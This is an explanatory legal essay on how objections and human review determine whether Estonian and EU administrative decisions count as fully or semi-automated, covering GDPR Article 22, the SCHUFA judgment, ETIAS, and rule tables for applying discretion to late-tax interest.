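# Fully and semi-automated administrative decisions: how an objection moves the line

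## Administrative decisions, discretion and the software that makes them

An administrative decision is a binding ruling by a public authority on the rights or duties of one person or firm. Examples include tax assessments and decisions on building permits and unemployment benefits. Authorities now use software to prepare many of these decisions and to make some of them entirely. Lawyers call a decision fully automated when no official takes part in the case, and semi-automated when an official examines what the software has prepared and approves, changes or rejects it.

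The same program may complete one case without an official but require one for the next, and the only difference may be that somebody objected in the second case.

Estonia is a convenient place to study the problem. In 2019 its parliament, the Riigikogu, allowed automated decisions on taxes, environmental charges and unemployment insurance, as Pilving and Mikiver (2020) report in *A Kratt as an Administrative Body*. (A kratt is a creature of Estonian folklore that does its master's work, and Estonians use the word for artificial intelligence. Pilving was then head of the Supreme Court's administrative law chamber, and Mikiver an adviser at the Ministry of Justice.) Estonia also has a general statute on how authorities must make decisions, the Riigikogu's *Administrative Procedure Act* (2001). Under that act an administrative decision settles an individual case, so a council's decision to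 set next year's tax rate for everybody does not count as one.

A decision takes effect when the authority notifies the person concerned, and it generally stays in force until it expires or somebody repeals it. This is true of most unlawful decisions too. A decision is void from the start only if it has a gross defect, such as naming no addressee or requiring someone to commit an offence. A decision that rests on a wrong figure is merely unlawful, and it binds the addressee until an authority or a court sets it aside.

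### Bound decisions, discretionary powers and undefined legal terms

Statutes differ in how much discretion they leave to whoever applies them, and land tax law leaves very little. Under the Riigikogu's *Land Tax Act*, each municipal council sets its rates by 1 October for the following year, within limits (for residential land, 0.1 to 1.0 per cent of the land's taxable value). The council also caps the yearly rise in the tax at between 10 and 100 per cent. The tax board then multiplies the taxable value by the rate, applies the cap where necessary, and deducts any exemptions and incentives.

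An invented plot has a taxable value of €30,000. Its municipality has a tax rate of 0.5 per cent, a 10 per cent cap on yearly increases and a €50 incentive for people who live on their land. Value times rate gives €150. If last year's tax before deductions was €120, the cap limits this year's to €132. The incentive then reduces the bill to €82, the result anybody would reach from the same facts.

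An Estonian land-tax notice is a bound decision, meaning that the law fixes its content once the authority has established the facts. The notices follow set rules throughout and, as Pilving and Mikiver remark, a computer needs no intelligence to produce them. Nobody has to sign them. The Estonian Tax and Customs Board estimated in *The 2026 land tax forecast is available in the e-services environment* (2025) that about 378,100 people were due to pay the tax for 2026. The board checks tax incentives automatically before it sends the notices.

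A bound decision can still be wrong if the facts behind it are wrong. The homeowner's incentive depends on the address in the population register, so an owner whose entry is out of date may lose the incentive. The recorded value of the land may also be wrong. Objections to a land-tax notice will mostly be about facts like these, because the choice people might really want to argue about is the rate, and the council set that months earlier.

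Suppose the law allows an authority to order the demolition of an unsafe building, but also to demand repairs or to wait. The authority then has a discretionary power, which the procedure act describes as a power to consider whether to decide at all or to choose between different decisions. More than one answer may be lawful, but officials must keep to the purpose of the power, take account of the relevant facts, weigh the legitimate interests and choose a proportionate measure. If the owner has already hired a builder to shore up the wall, that bears directly on the choice, yet a list of standard questions can easily miss it. Officials may follow general guidelines, but Pilving and Mikiver insist that officials keep both the right and the duty to depart from them when a case is atypical. Whether rules written in advance can replace that judgement is disputed.

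An undefined legal term, a statutory word that somebody has to interpret before applying it, poses a different problem. "Danger" is an example. The Riigikogu's *Law Enforcement Act* (2011), which uses "threat" in its English translation, defines the word as a situation in which, on an objective assessment, a disturbance in the near future is "likely enough". The act also has a lower grade, the suspicion of a threat, for cases where the probability is insufficient but nobody can rule out a disturbance, and a higher one, the immediate threat, for a disturbance that is already happening or very probably about to start. It doesn't give a numerical probability for any of the three.

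In the same section, the legislature set exact thresholds for property, which is of "significant value" above ten times the monthly minimum wage and of "great value" above a hundred times. A program can apply those thresholds. With enough data, it could also estimate the probability that a fish-processing plant will poison somebody, but even an accurate estimate would not supply the threshold to compare it with. Pilving and Mikiver argue that setting that threshold is a legal judgement which depends on how much weight the interests at stake deserve, here the health of consumers and the freedom to run a business.

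The same provision often contains both an undefined term and a discretionary power. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, imagines a local rule under which a health authority that finds rotten fruit at a vendor's must pick the best of several responses, including closing the shop, imposing a fine and publicising the matter in the local newspaper. The authority must decide whether the fruit counts as rotten, which is the condition for acting, and then choose the consequence. Covilla uses "discretion" for both decisions, but it is better to keep the word for the choice of consequence, because courts may treat the two differently. In Estonia, according to Pilving and Mikiver, when the police want to expel a foreign repeat offender, the courts fully review the finding that the person is dangerous, but their review is more limited on whether to act on that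 danger and how long to keep the person out. The distinction is less sharp in Spain, where, Covilla reports, there is still debate over whether an undefined term has one right answer in a given case or several.

### The course of a procedure

A procedure begins either with an application, such as one for a building permit, or on the authority's own initiative. In the unsafe-building case, the authority would normally start the procedure itself, by notifying the owner or taking its first formal step towards him.

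Under the procedure act of the Riigikogu, the authority must then establish the relevant facts and, if necessary, collect evidence on its own initiative. It can call for documents, hear witnesses and experts, or visit the site. The people involved must also disclose the relevant facts they know. If an applicant for a favourable decision fails to do so, the authority may refuse to review the application.

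Before it decides, the authority must offer a hearing, which is a chance to state one's view and raise objections in writing, orally or in some other suitable form. The authority may skip the hearing in an emergency, for example, or if advance notice would defeat the purpose of the decision, or if more than fifty people are party to the case. It may also skip the hearing if the decision does not go against the person, or if the decision relies on what the person has said and needs no further information. The last two exceptions are important for automation because an application that the authority grants on the applicant's own data is among the easiest to automate, and the law may not require a hearing for it.

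The authority then issues its decision, normally in writing and with reasons. The reasons must give the factual and legal basis and, where the authority had discretion, the considerations behind its choice. If the authority grants an application and restricts nobody else's rights, it may leave out the facts. The decision must also explain how to contest it.

A person who thinks a decision violates their rights can file an administrative challenge, a formal request for reconsideration made before any court case. They ordinarily have thirty days from when they learned, or should have learned, of the decision. They file the challenge with the authority that issued the decision, which can accept it at once or pass it to its supervisory body. If there is no such body, or the supervisor is a minister, the authority generally decides the challenge itself, which is a weaker safeguard. The reviewer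 examines whether the decision was lawful and served its purpose, normally within ten days, with an extension of up to thirty if the case needs more work. The reviewer can repeal all or part of the decision, order a new one, or dismiss the challenge.

If the challenge is dismissed, the person can go to an administrative court, where, according to Pilving and Mikiver, judges generally check a discretionary decision for rationality and proportionality. An owner who accepts that demolition was one lawful option but thinks repair would have been wiser probably has a better chance in the challenge than in court.

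A person can object at two points, in the hearing before the decision and by administrative challenge after it, and people use the word "objection" for both. Before the decision, nothing binds the owner of the unsafe building, and an informal message about the builder may be enough. Afterwards, he faces an order in force and a deadline. His challenge must identify the order, explain how it violates his rights and make a clear claim. Filing it does not by itself stop the demolition, although the reviewer may suspend the order.

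If the authority ignores what the owner said at the hearing, he will usually have to wait for the decision and contest the fault and the decision together. He cannot have the decision repealed for a procedural fault that could not have affected the result. It will often be easy to argue that a proper hearing might have changed a discretionary decision, but hard when the decision is bound and the facts are undisputed.

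### Expert systems, machine learning and language models

Writers on this subject often call very different programs artificial intelligence. Covilla, for example, includes expert systems, machine learning and large language models. How a program arrives at its output matters for administrative law because the authority must give the person a reason for its decision.

An expert system, such as the one that calculates land tax, applies rules that people have written in advance and does not learn from data. If its designers have it record each step, it can list the facts it used and the rules it applied. For a bound decision, this list comes close to the factual and legal basis that the procedure act requires. However, it does not explain why the rules are the right reading of the law, which only the people who wrote them can do. Writing the rules required interpreting the statute, and Pilving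 and Mikiver point out that the people affected have no effective say at that stage.

A machine-learning model gets its working rule from examples. In the common form, supervised learning, developers start with past cases for which they know both the inputs and the correct output. Pilving and Mikiver illustrate the idea with the simplest such model, a linear regression:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

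Here ŷ is the estimate, such as the price of a flat. The x's are the inputs, such as floor area, number of rooms and distance from the centre, and each w is a weight that determines how much its input counts. Training means adjusting the weights, sometimes millions of times, until the estimates are as close as possible to the known prices. Larger models combine many such equations. The result is a statistical correlation, which may be very accurate but is not a legal ground for any decision.

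A person can see why a model with three weights gave its answer, but nobody can do so when the number of weights is very large, and the authority has to use indirect methods. It can change one input at a time to see when the output flips, or fit a simpler model that roughly imitates the complicated one. Pilving and Mikiver think these methods solve only part of the problem. They explain a statistical judgement, which may be enough where the question is itself statistical, such as what a new railway will do to a protected species, but they do not explain why one provision applies rather than another. Opacity can also have non-technical causes. From 2011, Houston used an algorithm in dismissing teachers, and the school administrator could not explain in court how it worked because, he said, he neither owned nor controlled the technology.

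Large language models are machine-learning models trained on enormous quantities of text to predict how a text continues. They generate an answer piece by piece, each piece depending on what came before. Asked about the unsafe building, such a model can draft an order with a page of reasons that may well read like the work of a competent official. But the model generates the reasons in the same way as the order, and nothing guarantees that they match what actually led to the conclusion.

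In 2020 Pilving and Mikiver called it naive to expect software that would soon engage in reasoned debate, which has proved a poor forecast of what programs could write. They also rejected programs that would compose legal-sounding arguments out of earlier decisions, calling the result an inadmissible semblance of reasoning, though they allowed an official to use such a draft after carefully checking its substance. This rejection may be unfair, since officials also sometimes find their reasons after they have made up their minds, and Pilving and Mikiver themselves say that the biochemistry of an official's brain is legally irrelevant and only the explanation matters. Their better argument is that the authority must itself be convinced that its decision is lawful, and an outsider must be able to trace how it came to that conviction. A well-written page from a language model is not evidence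 that anyone at the authority was convinced.

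## What makes a decision fully or semi-automated

Pilving and Mikiver call an automated decision semi-automated as soon as an official approves it. They add that the software sometimes uses criteria set by its designers to determine whether it can finish a case itself, such as a tax refund claim, or must pass it to an official.

The definition also needs to require that the official examine the case, because an official can "approve" a decision without reading it. Pilving and Mikiver themselves warn against such rubber-stamping.

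An authority may prefer the looser term "semi-automated" because it may let the authority avoid asking parliament for approval. Pilving and Mikiver think an authority needs no special legal provision if software merely helps to prepare a decision, for example by forecasting a factory's emissions before an official rules on its environmental permit. If the official only rubber-stamps the result, or there is no official, they think parliament may have to approve the arrangement.

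### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article can apply whatever the technology, including expert systems and machine learning. One of the exceptions lets national law authorise such decisions if it also protects the people concerned.

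Palmiotto (2024) explains in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that the European data protection authorities' guidelines treat a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human intervention", which requires somebody with the authority and competence to influence the result. Under the guidelines, a public authority cannot avoid the article just by having somebody press a button, as a literal reading of "solely" would allow.

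The first judgment on Article 22 from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), generally known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, on the assumption that people with similar characteristics behave similarly. A lender turned down a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score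 could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22(1) to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores by automated profiling, which met the second condition. The third depended on what lenders did with the scores, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the consumer's score was too low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

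The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory act and the bank's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 and would have no duty under the GDPR to explain the logic of its scores. The bank generally could not explain that logic because it would not know it.

The judgment leaves some doubt about how strongly a lender must rely on a score. The CJEU took "almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court's findings, and Palmiotto expects the test to be harder to apply where the evidence is less clear. If officials followed a score in 70 per cent of cases, they would be using some discretion, but the score might still determine the outcome for most people.

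Public authorities use scores too. Suppose an employment office buys them from a private firm, and its officials refuse a training grant to nearly everybody who scores below 40. In administrative law, the refusal is the decision, and an official made it. After SCHUFA, the score is probably also a decision, and a solely automated one. The position is less clear if the office calculates the scores itself. The office would hold both the score and the logic behind it, so the gap in legal protection that concerned the CJEU would be smaller, although the applicant would be no more likely to get the grant.

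Article 22 also leaves out some fully automated administrative decisions. The GDPR protects natural persons, so the article does not cover a land-tax notice addressed to a company, even if no official took part in the decision.

The wording of Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed an amendment that would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states no longer contained the amendment. In June 2026 the legislative file was on its way to the European Parliament, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

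### The software, the procedure and the single decision

The same system can produce both fully and semi-automated decisions, so describing the whole system as one or the other, as people often do, can be wrong for most of its decisions. An example is ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who do not need a visa. Under its rules, as Palmiotto describes them, software checks each application against police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. The software issues the authorisation if it finds no match; otherwise, staff in the responsible member state process the application by hand and decide whether to grant it.

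Suppose that 10,000 people apply, the software finds a match for 400 of them, and officials decide those 400 cases, refusing 100. If we classify each decision separately, 9,600 decisions (96 per cent) were fully automated, but none of the refusals were. Calling the whole system semi-automated because officials handle the difficult cases would be false of those 9,600 decisions, and calling it fully automated would be wrong because an official made every refusal.

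Most ETIAS decisions involve no official. The EU's visa database runs a similar automated risk assessment on applicants, but a caseworker processes every application. Palmiotto therefore says that whether Article 22 applies depends on how an authority uses a system in a particular case, regardless of the type of system.

The classification matters because a person subject to a solely automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, and the authority has to tell people that such decisions exist. If an authority calls its whole system semi-automated, people may never learn that they have these rights.

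The Norwegian immigration directorate automates family immigration and citizenship applications only where the answer is yes, and caseworkers assess the others. Palmiotto follows two other scholars, Veale and Binns, in concluding that Article 22 covers favourable decisions too, because Article 22(1) does not mention adverse effects, whereas the parallel EU rule for law enforcement does.

An authority may also automate some steps of a procedure and leave the decision to an official. Palmiotto proposes classifying such cases by what the authority has automated and for what purpose. Drawing on a survey of migration and asylum systems in Europe, she distinguishes software that sorts cases, software that flags people as suspects, and software that generates evidence, for instance by identifying the language an asylum seeker speaks.

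Britain's post-Brexit settlement scheme for EU citizens, which had received more than 7.2 million applications by the end of March 2023, used software to send more complex cases to more senior caseworkers. The Home Office's tool for detecting sham marriages sorted couples into green and red. An official took the final decision in both schemes, but a red result from the marriage tool could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days to the wedding.

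When campaigners challenged a third tool, which sorted visa applicants into three risk levels partly by nationality, the Home Office argued that the tool only allocated applications and that an official decided them. Yet officials were more likely to refuse applicants of certain nationalities and took longer over their cases. The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the challenge.

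Palmiotto thinks neither sorting nor flagging is a decision under Article 22, because an official chooses what to do next, "at least formally". I think that qualification matters after SCHUFA.

 If officers delay nearly every wedding with a red result, the flag has much the same effect as OQ's credit score did.

Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, classifies whole decisions instead, as human, automated or hybrid. She combines this with the older division between bound and discretionary decisions, which gives six categories. A fine from a speed camera is bound and automated. A social benefit that an official grants after seeing an AI-generated score is hybrid, and may be discretionary. Some bound decisions remain entirely human because the authority lacks the technical resources or trained staff to automate them, or because politicians do not want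 them automated.

Her hybrid class is close to what Pilving and Mikiver call semi-automated, and it is useful for identifying whether an official took part. It is less useful for judging how much the software mattered, because it includes both officials who look at a score and disregard it and officials who always follow it. Palmiotto's categories are more helpful for judging this because they show what the official received from the software and what could happen to the person as a result.

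Ferrari Zumbini also notes that lawyers disagree about the status of an automatic rejection of an application that an official later adopts. It could already be a final decision, which the applicant could contest at once, or only an internal step. If officials nearly always adopt the result, SCHUFA suggests that the automatic rejection is a decision under data protection law, but the judgment does not settle when the applicant can appeal under administrative law.

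### Objections before and after the decision

An objection can bring an official into a case that the software would otherwise have finished. Its effect on the classification depends on whether the authority has already issued the decision.

For example, an authority's software might propose cutting a benefit from €300 a month to €240. The authority tells the recipient in a letter on 1 March that it will issue the decision on 15 March unless she objects. She replies on 10 March that the software has counted income from a job she has lost. An official examines the file, agrees with her and leaves the benefit at €300. The authority has made one decision, and it is semi-automated. If she had not replied, the software would have issued the cut and the decision would have been fully automated.

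Now suppose the software cuts her benefit on 1 March and the letter gives her a month to ask for a human review. She makes the same point on 10 March, and an official again agrees. This time there are two decisions. Software alone made the first, which bound her until the official's decision replaced it. The official can restore the lost money, but the first decision was still made without an official.

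Pilving and Mikiver suggest that, for some routine, favourable decisions, the authority should first issue an automatic decision and then give the person a month to apply for a manual one. Ferrari Zumbini reports that in Austria the person must be able to intervene earlier, by halting the automated process before it ends and asking for a human assessment.

The two letters may look alike to the recipient, but the resulting decisions are counted differently. Suppose each letter goes to 1,000 people and 50 of them object. With the first letter, the authority makes 950 fully automated decisions and 50 semi-automated ones. With the second, it makes 1,000 fully automated decisions and then 50 review decisions, which may be semi-automated, if the official works from a new draft by the software, or entirely human.

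An official does not always handle an objection. If the recipient had objected to the first proposal by ticking a box to say she no longer had the job, and the software had recalculated the benefit by itself, the decision would have been fully automated.

A right to human review does not by itself make every decision semi-automated. Anyone who wants an official can have one, which may be a good reason to permit the procedure, but no official is involved in a case where nobody asked for one. Article 22(3) of the GDPR supports this reading. It requires a right to human intervention for some of the solely automated decisions that the regulation allows, which would make little sense if the right itself stopped them from being solely automated. The CJEU also held that the prohibition in Article 22 applies even if the person does not invoke it.

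### Five borderline cases

If an official approves 200 drafts with one click and nobody examines any of the cases, the decisions are fully automated, although Pilving and Mikiver's short definition would make them semi-automated because an official approved them. Palmiotto considers a decision solely automated when a person simply accepts the output as a "token gesture". If the official had first checked three of the drafts and could have changed them, those three would be semi-automated and the other 197 would still be fully automated. Checking the total cost of the batch would not count as examining anybody's case.

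Another official sets an income threshold of €900 for a hardship payment and takes no further part in the cases. Ferrari Zumbini points out that whoever fixes the weights and thresholds exercises discretion in advance, so this may be the most important choice in the procedure. The individual decisions are still fully automated. People write the rules of every expert system, so if writing rules counted as taking part in a case, no expert system could make a fully automated decision.

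Suppose next that officials check a random 2 per cent of 5,000 decisions. If they examine those 100 cases before the software issues the decisions, and can change the result, then 100 decisions are semi-automated and 4,900 are fully automated. If they examine them afterwards, all 5,000 are fully automated. Ferrari Zumbini mentions sampling as one way for British authorities to keep some oversight when there are too many decisions to check one by one. Officials who find an error in the sample may have the program corrected, which helps later applicants but does not involve an official in their cases.

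Software can also pass a case to an official when nobody has objected, for example because two registers give different addresses for the applicant. If the official examines a draft the software has prepared, the decision is semi-automated, just as it would be after an objection. If there is no draft and the official works out the answer from the file, it is better to call the decision human and the sorting automated. If the rule for passing cases on misses a case that needed an official, the decision is fully automated, and the authority may never notice the mistake.

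In a final example, the software is about to grant a building permit that the applicant is happy with, and a neighbour objects that the extension will block her light. An official examines the objection and permits a smaller extension. The decision is semi-automated because an official took part in it, even though the applicant never asked for an official. If the neighbour had learned of the permit only when the builders arrived, the permit would already have been a fully automated decision, and her challenge would have led to a second decision. Article 22 might not help her, because it protects the person whose data the authority processes, and the software may have processed only the applicant's data.

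Permits are awkward for any system that automates only favourable decisions, because a permit can benefit the applicant and harm the neighbours. For decisions that are routine but not quite mechanical, Pilving and Mikiver would allow full automation only if the decision is favourable and has no negative side effects for the public. They also say that the public must be able to comment on environmental permits and spatial plans. If the software invites objections only from the applicant, an official may not learn that a neighbour would lose light before the permit is issued.

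## How a rule-based system can apply a discretionary power

A program that follows written rules makes no choices when it runs. If an authority wants such a program to apply a discretionary power, people have to decide beforehand how to use that power for a whole class of cases. Authorities have long done something similar in internal guidelines that tell officials how to use a power in ordinary cases.

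Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs believes that software can apply a discretionary power too. The explanatory memorandum to its bill on automated procedure gives the example of interest on late tax. The ministry argues that a system can weigh whether to charge the interest if it has data on how late the payment was, whether the taxpayer has been late repeatedly, and the taxpayer's earlier history. Paloma Krõõt Tupay and Monika Mikiver (who also co-wrote the kratt article), lawyers at the University of Tartu, quote this passage and reject its argument in their faculty's opinion on the bill, Tartu Ülikool's *Arvamus eelnõule "Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus"* (2026).

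### From a power to a table

The authority starts by listing the options the law allows. For late tax, suppose these are to charge full interest, half or none. An incomplete list narrows the power. If the law also lets officials postpone the interest until a sick taxpayer is back at work, but nobody lists that option, the software will never postpone the interest.

The authority then selects the relevant facts. The ministry names three, but none can be used until it is defined more precisely. Counting the days late requires a rule for deadlines that fall on a Sunday. "Repeatedly" needs a period and a minimum, to settle whether a payment that was €2 short eighteen months ago should count. "History" could mean unpaid debts or years of paying on time. Each fact has to become a field that the software can fill, which favours facts already in the authority's registers. For example, a tax board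 knows when a payment arrived but usually not why it was late.

The next step is to write the rules that link the facts to the options. Pilving and Mikiver point out that laws often set a goal instead of giving step-by-step instructions, as with discretionary powers. Whoever writes the rules has to turn that goal into instructions of the form "if A, then B". Here the goal might be to make people pay on time without punishing them for accidents, and the rule-writer has to express it as a number of days.

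Finally, the authority defines the cases that the software must not finish. The software can detect some of them from its own data, for instance because the sum is large or two registers contain conflicting data. If the data do not show what makes a case unusual, the authority depends on somebody telling it.

An invented table for late tax might look like this. The software goes through the rules in order and applies the first one that fits.

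| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The interest would exceed €500, or two records conflict, or the taxpayer has given a reason for paying late | Stop; an official decides |
| 2 | The payment was up to 10 days late, with no other late payment in the past 24 months and no tax debt sent to a bailiff in the past five years | No interest |
| 3 | The payment was 11 to 30 days late, and the record is otherwise as clean as in rule 2 | Half the interest |
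| 4 | Any other late payment | Full interest |

A power to charge interest where appropriate does not set a ten-day limit. Seven or fourteen days would have been just as lawful, and whoever entered ten into the system decided the matter for everybody who pays a week or two late. The limit also creates a small jump in the interest owed. At 0.05 per cent a day, €4,000 of unpaid tax accrues €2 of interest a day. A taxpayer with a clean record owes no interest when paying ten days late and €11 when paying eleven days late.

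If the authority publishes the table, some taxpayers will notice that they can pay ten days late without charge every couple of years. Pilving and Mikiver mention that authorities sometimes want a system to be opaque so that people cannot deceive it. For a charge like this one, secrecy seems worse, because a taxpayer who cannot see the rules cannot tell that one late payment last year has doubled the bill.

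### Two late taxpayers

Jaan and Liis each owe €4,000, due on 1 March. Both pay on 25 March, 24 days late. Both also paid late once last year, and neither has ever had a debt sent to a bailiff. The interest for each comes to €4,000 × 0.0005 × 24 = €48.

Jaan gives no reason. The sum is small and the records agree, so rule 1 does not stop the case. Rules 2 and 3 do not apply because of his earlier late payment, and rule 4 leaves him with the full €48. No official has taken part, so the decision is fully automated. An official with the same file and guidelines would probably have made the same decision.

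Liis writes that she was in hospital from 3 to 21 March. The table has no field for this. The last part of rule 1 stops the software, and an official reads her letter alongside the draft. Without that part, the software would have gone on to rule 4 and charged her €48, as if she had written nothing. The official might waive the interest. But the tax was due two days before she went into hospital, and she took four days to pay after she came out, so the official might instead charge half or confirm the whole amount. The decision is semi-automated whichever the official chooses.

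Rule 1 doesn't test whether a reason is any good. The software only has to check whether a box on a form is empty, and somebody who writes "I forgot" gets an official as well. A rule that stopped the case only for serious reasons would save the officials some work, but then the software would have to judge the reasons, and a program of this kind cannot read a letter. (Whether a language model could is a separate question.)

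The authority could add a field for hospital stays, with dates. Other taxpayers will have different reasons, such as nursing a dying parent or having an account frozen by the bank through no fault of their own. Adding fields for the common reasons makes sense, since officials will end up treating them alike anyway, but there will always be some reason missing from the list because nobody thought of it.

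Pilving and Mikiver conclude from this that an algorithm that people have fully defined is not suited to discretionary decisions, because circumstances are unpredictable. That seems right for a table with only rules 2 to 4, but too strong for the whole table, which sends a case to an official if the taxpayer mentions an unforeseen circumstance.

### Can rules written in advance replace weighing?

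The ministry mainly argues that software can make a discretionary decision once somebody has standardised the considerations. The system then selects from a limited set of options by its own logic. The ministry says that with a very precise algorithm and good data, the software can assess the important circumstances and decide correctly.

Tartu Ülikool replies that weighing is more than a technical choice between options. An official has to connect the purpose of the provision with the circumstances of the case and the person's fundamental rights, and judge which circumstance is decisive. Applying even standard criteria requires that judgement. Software applies either fixed rules or a probabilistic model, and in the faculty's view neither amounts to weighing.

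The faculty is right about the software, but less clearly right about the authority. Somebody did weigh punctual payment against leniency when they chose the ten days, and Jaan has given no reason to weigh them again in his case. The ministry's example is weak because it holds only if the system has all the relevant information. A system that has the delay, the repetition and the history may still lack much of what is relevant, as it did in Liis's case.

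Some of the faculty's other objections apply mainly to machine learning, such as the warning that an algorithm's decision can often be explained only in general terms. If the software uses a table, the authority can tell Jaan which rule it applied, and that he would have owed €24 instead of €48 if he had not paid late last year. As with any expert system, the people who wrote the rule have to supply the reasons for it.

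The faculty also cites SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from many authorities to pick out people who might be abusing benefits or evading tax. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because it was unclear which risk indicators the system used and impossible to assess how its algorithm worked. This is a good argument against secret scoring, but a much weaker one against four published rules.

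An authority could also skip the table and train a model on officials' past decisions. Pilving and Mikiver disagree with optimists who expect machine learning to work within the limits of discretion before long. Their first reason is that discretionary decisions are too unusual to supply enough data. This is persuasive for siting a landfill, one of their examples, but not for late tax, where a tax board may have thousands of similar cases a year.

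Those thousands of late-tax files don't record everything that influenced the decisions. Suppose officials sometimes waived the interest after a taxpayer telephoned about an illness, and nobody recorded the call. The model would be trained on identical files with different outcomes, and it could not learn that illness made the difference. The Tartu lawyers add that a model will reproduce past unfairness towards a group even if its data doesn't record who belongs to the group, because income or neighbourhood can stand in for the missing information. A reader can at least check whether a table has a column for neighbourhood.

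### Alexy's formula

Lawyers have tried to write weighing down as mathematics. Pilving and Mikiver use a formula by the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, and they apply it to the fish-processing plant mentioned earlier, which is infected with a dangerous bacterium and may have to close:

Wᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ · Wᵢ · Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ · Wⱼ · Rⱼ)

Let i be the health of consumers and j the freedom to run a business. Iᵢ is the harm to health if the plant stays open, and Iⱼ the harm to the business if it closes. Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the weights of the two interests regardless of the case. Rᵢ and Rⱼ express how reliable the assumptions about each harm are. If the result is above 1, health prevails and the authority should close the plant. If it is below 1, the plant should stay open.

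Alexy suggests scoring harm as 1, 2 or 4 (light, moderate or serious) and reliability as 1, ½ or ¼ (certain, plausible or not evidently false). Suppose the harm is serious on both sides (4 and 4), and health has a general weight of 4 against 2 for business. Closure is certain to hurt the firm (1), but it is only plausible that the bacterium will make anybody ill (½). The formula gives (4 · 4 · ½) / (4 · 2 · 1) = 1, which is a tie.

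If a laboratory then confirms the danger, Rᵢ rises to 1 and the result to 2, so the plant closes. The plant stays open if the inspector thinks the danger is merely not evidently false, because Rᵢ is then ¼ and the result is 0.5. The general weights matter just as much, since giving business a 4 instead of a 2 produces only a tie even when the danger is certain.

The choice of options changes the result too. Perhaps the authority could close only the infected production line, which would do the firm moderate harm. With the original values and a 2 for that harm, the result is (4 · 4 · ½) / (2 · 2 · 1) = 2, and the authority should close the line. An official has to think of this option, because the formula doesn't produce it.

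Any spreadsheet can do this arithmetic. A bacteriologist can help with Rᵢ, and an accountant can estimate what closure would cost the firm. But no one can measure whether health deserves a 4 and business a 2, and whoever assigns those numbers has more or less decided the case. Pilving and Mikiver argue that writing legal principles as formulas does not by itself make them usable for machine learning.

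The late-tax table depends on the same kind of judgement, though it is unstated. Letting people off for ten days puts leniency ahead of punctuality up to that point, although nobody had to write down a weight for either. In Liis's case, the judgement is about how serious it is to charge €48 to a woman who has just come out of hospital. Financially, the burden is light, or perhaps moderate if she is living on sickness benefit. Somebody has to make that judgement before the software can store it.

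### Guidelines and the failure to exercise discretion

Officials have a duty to depart from a guideline in an atypical case, and they can identify such a case by reading, for example, a letter from a hospital. A program that only applies the guideline cannot do this, which weakens the argument that automation changes little because officials follow guidelines anyway.

If an official told Liis that the guideline prescribed €48 and nothing could be done, the decision would have a legal defect that German lawyers call *Ermessensausfall*, a failure to exercise discretion. An authority that has a choice but acts as if it had none decides unlawfully, even if it could have lawfully chosen the same result. Full interest might have been defensible for somebody who was already late when she fell ill, but the official would have had to consider alternatives first.

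Software that ran only rules 2 to 4 would commit this fault in every atypical case. Jaan's case under the full table is harder. No official exercised discretion over him, but one can argue that the authority exercised some of its discretion when it adopted the table, and kept the rest open for anyone who gave a reason.

An English case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), gives the second reading some support. A government department refused a company a grant for gas cylinders because they cost about £20 each and its policy excluded items below £25, even though the company had spent more than £4 million on them in total. The House of Lords ruled against the company. It accepted that a department handling very many similar applications may have a policy precise enough to be called a rule, provided the department still listens to anyone with something new to say. By that standard,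 the table is lawful because of the last part of rule 1, which is the only part that lets Liis say something new.

Estonian law may require an authority to do more than hear taxpayers, because one that waits for them to write in does little to collect evidence on its own initiative. A court might well find waiting sufficient for €48 of interest, but it is less likely to do so for a demolition order.

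According to Pilving and Mikiver, the drafters of Estonia's 2019 provision on automated tax decisions did not think decisions involving discretion could be automated. They said so in the explanatory report but left the restriction out of the law. A few years later, the justice ministry used a tax example to show that discretionary decisions can be automated.

### Human error and errors at scale

The ministry also points out that human officials make mistakes and sometimes fail to give proper reasons. It says the right algorithm in the right situation can increase the share of lawful decisions and reduce costs.

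Tartu Ülikool argues that what matters under the rule of law is whether the process itself meets the law's requirements, not whether decisions can turn out wrong. But errors still matter to the people they affect, such as someone wrongly charged by a tired official. If software made far fewer mistakes, that would be a serious reason to use it, whatever theory of legal reasoning one accepts.

The faculty's better objection is that software repeats its mistakes. Suppose a tax board handles 40,000 late payments a year. Officials get 3 per cent wrong, making 1,200 errors of every sort, some in the taxpayer's favour. The software gets only 1 per cent wrong, but its 400 errors all come from one faulty line that ignores public holidays, so they all go against the taxpayer and will happen again next year. Pilving and Mikiver likewise warn that a large number of decisions magnifies the effect of any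 error rate.

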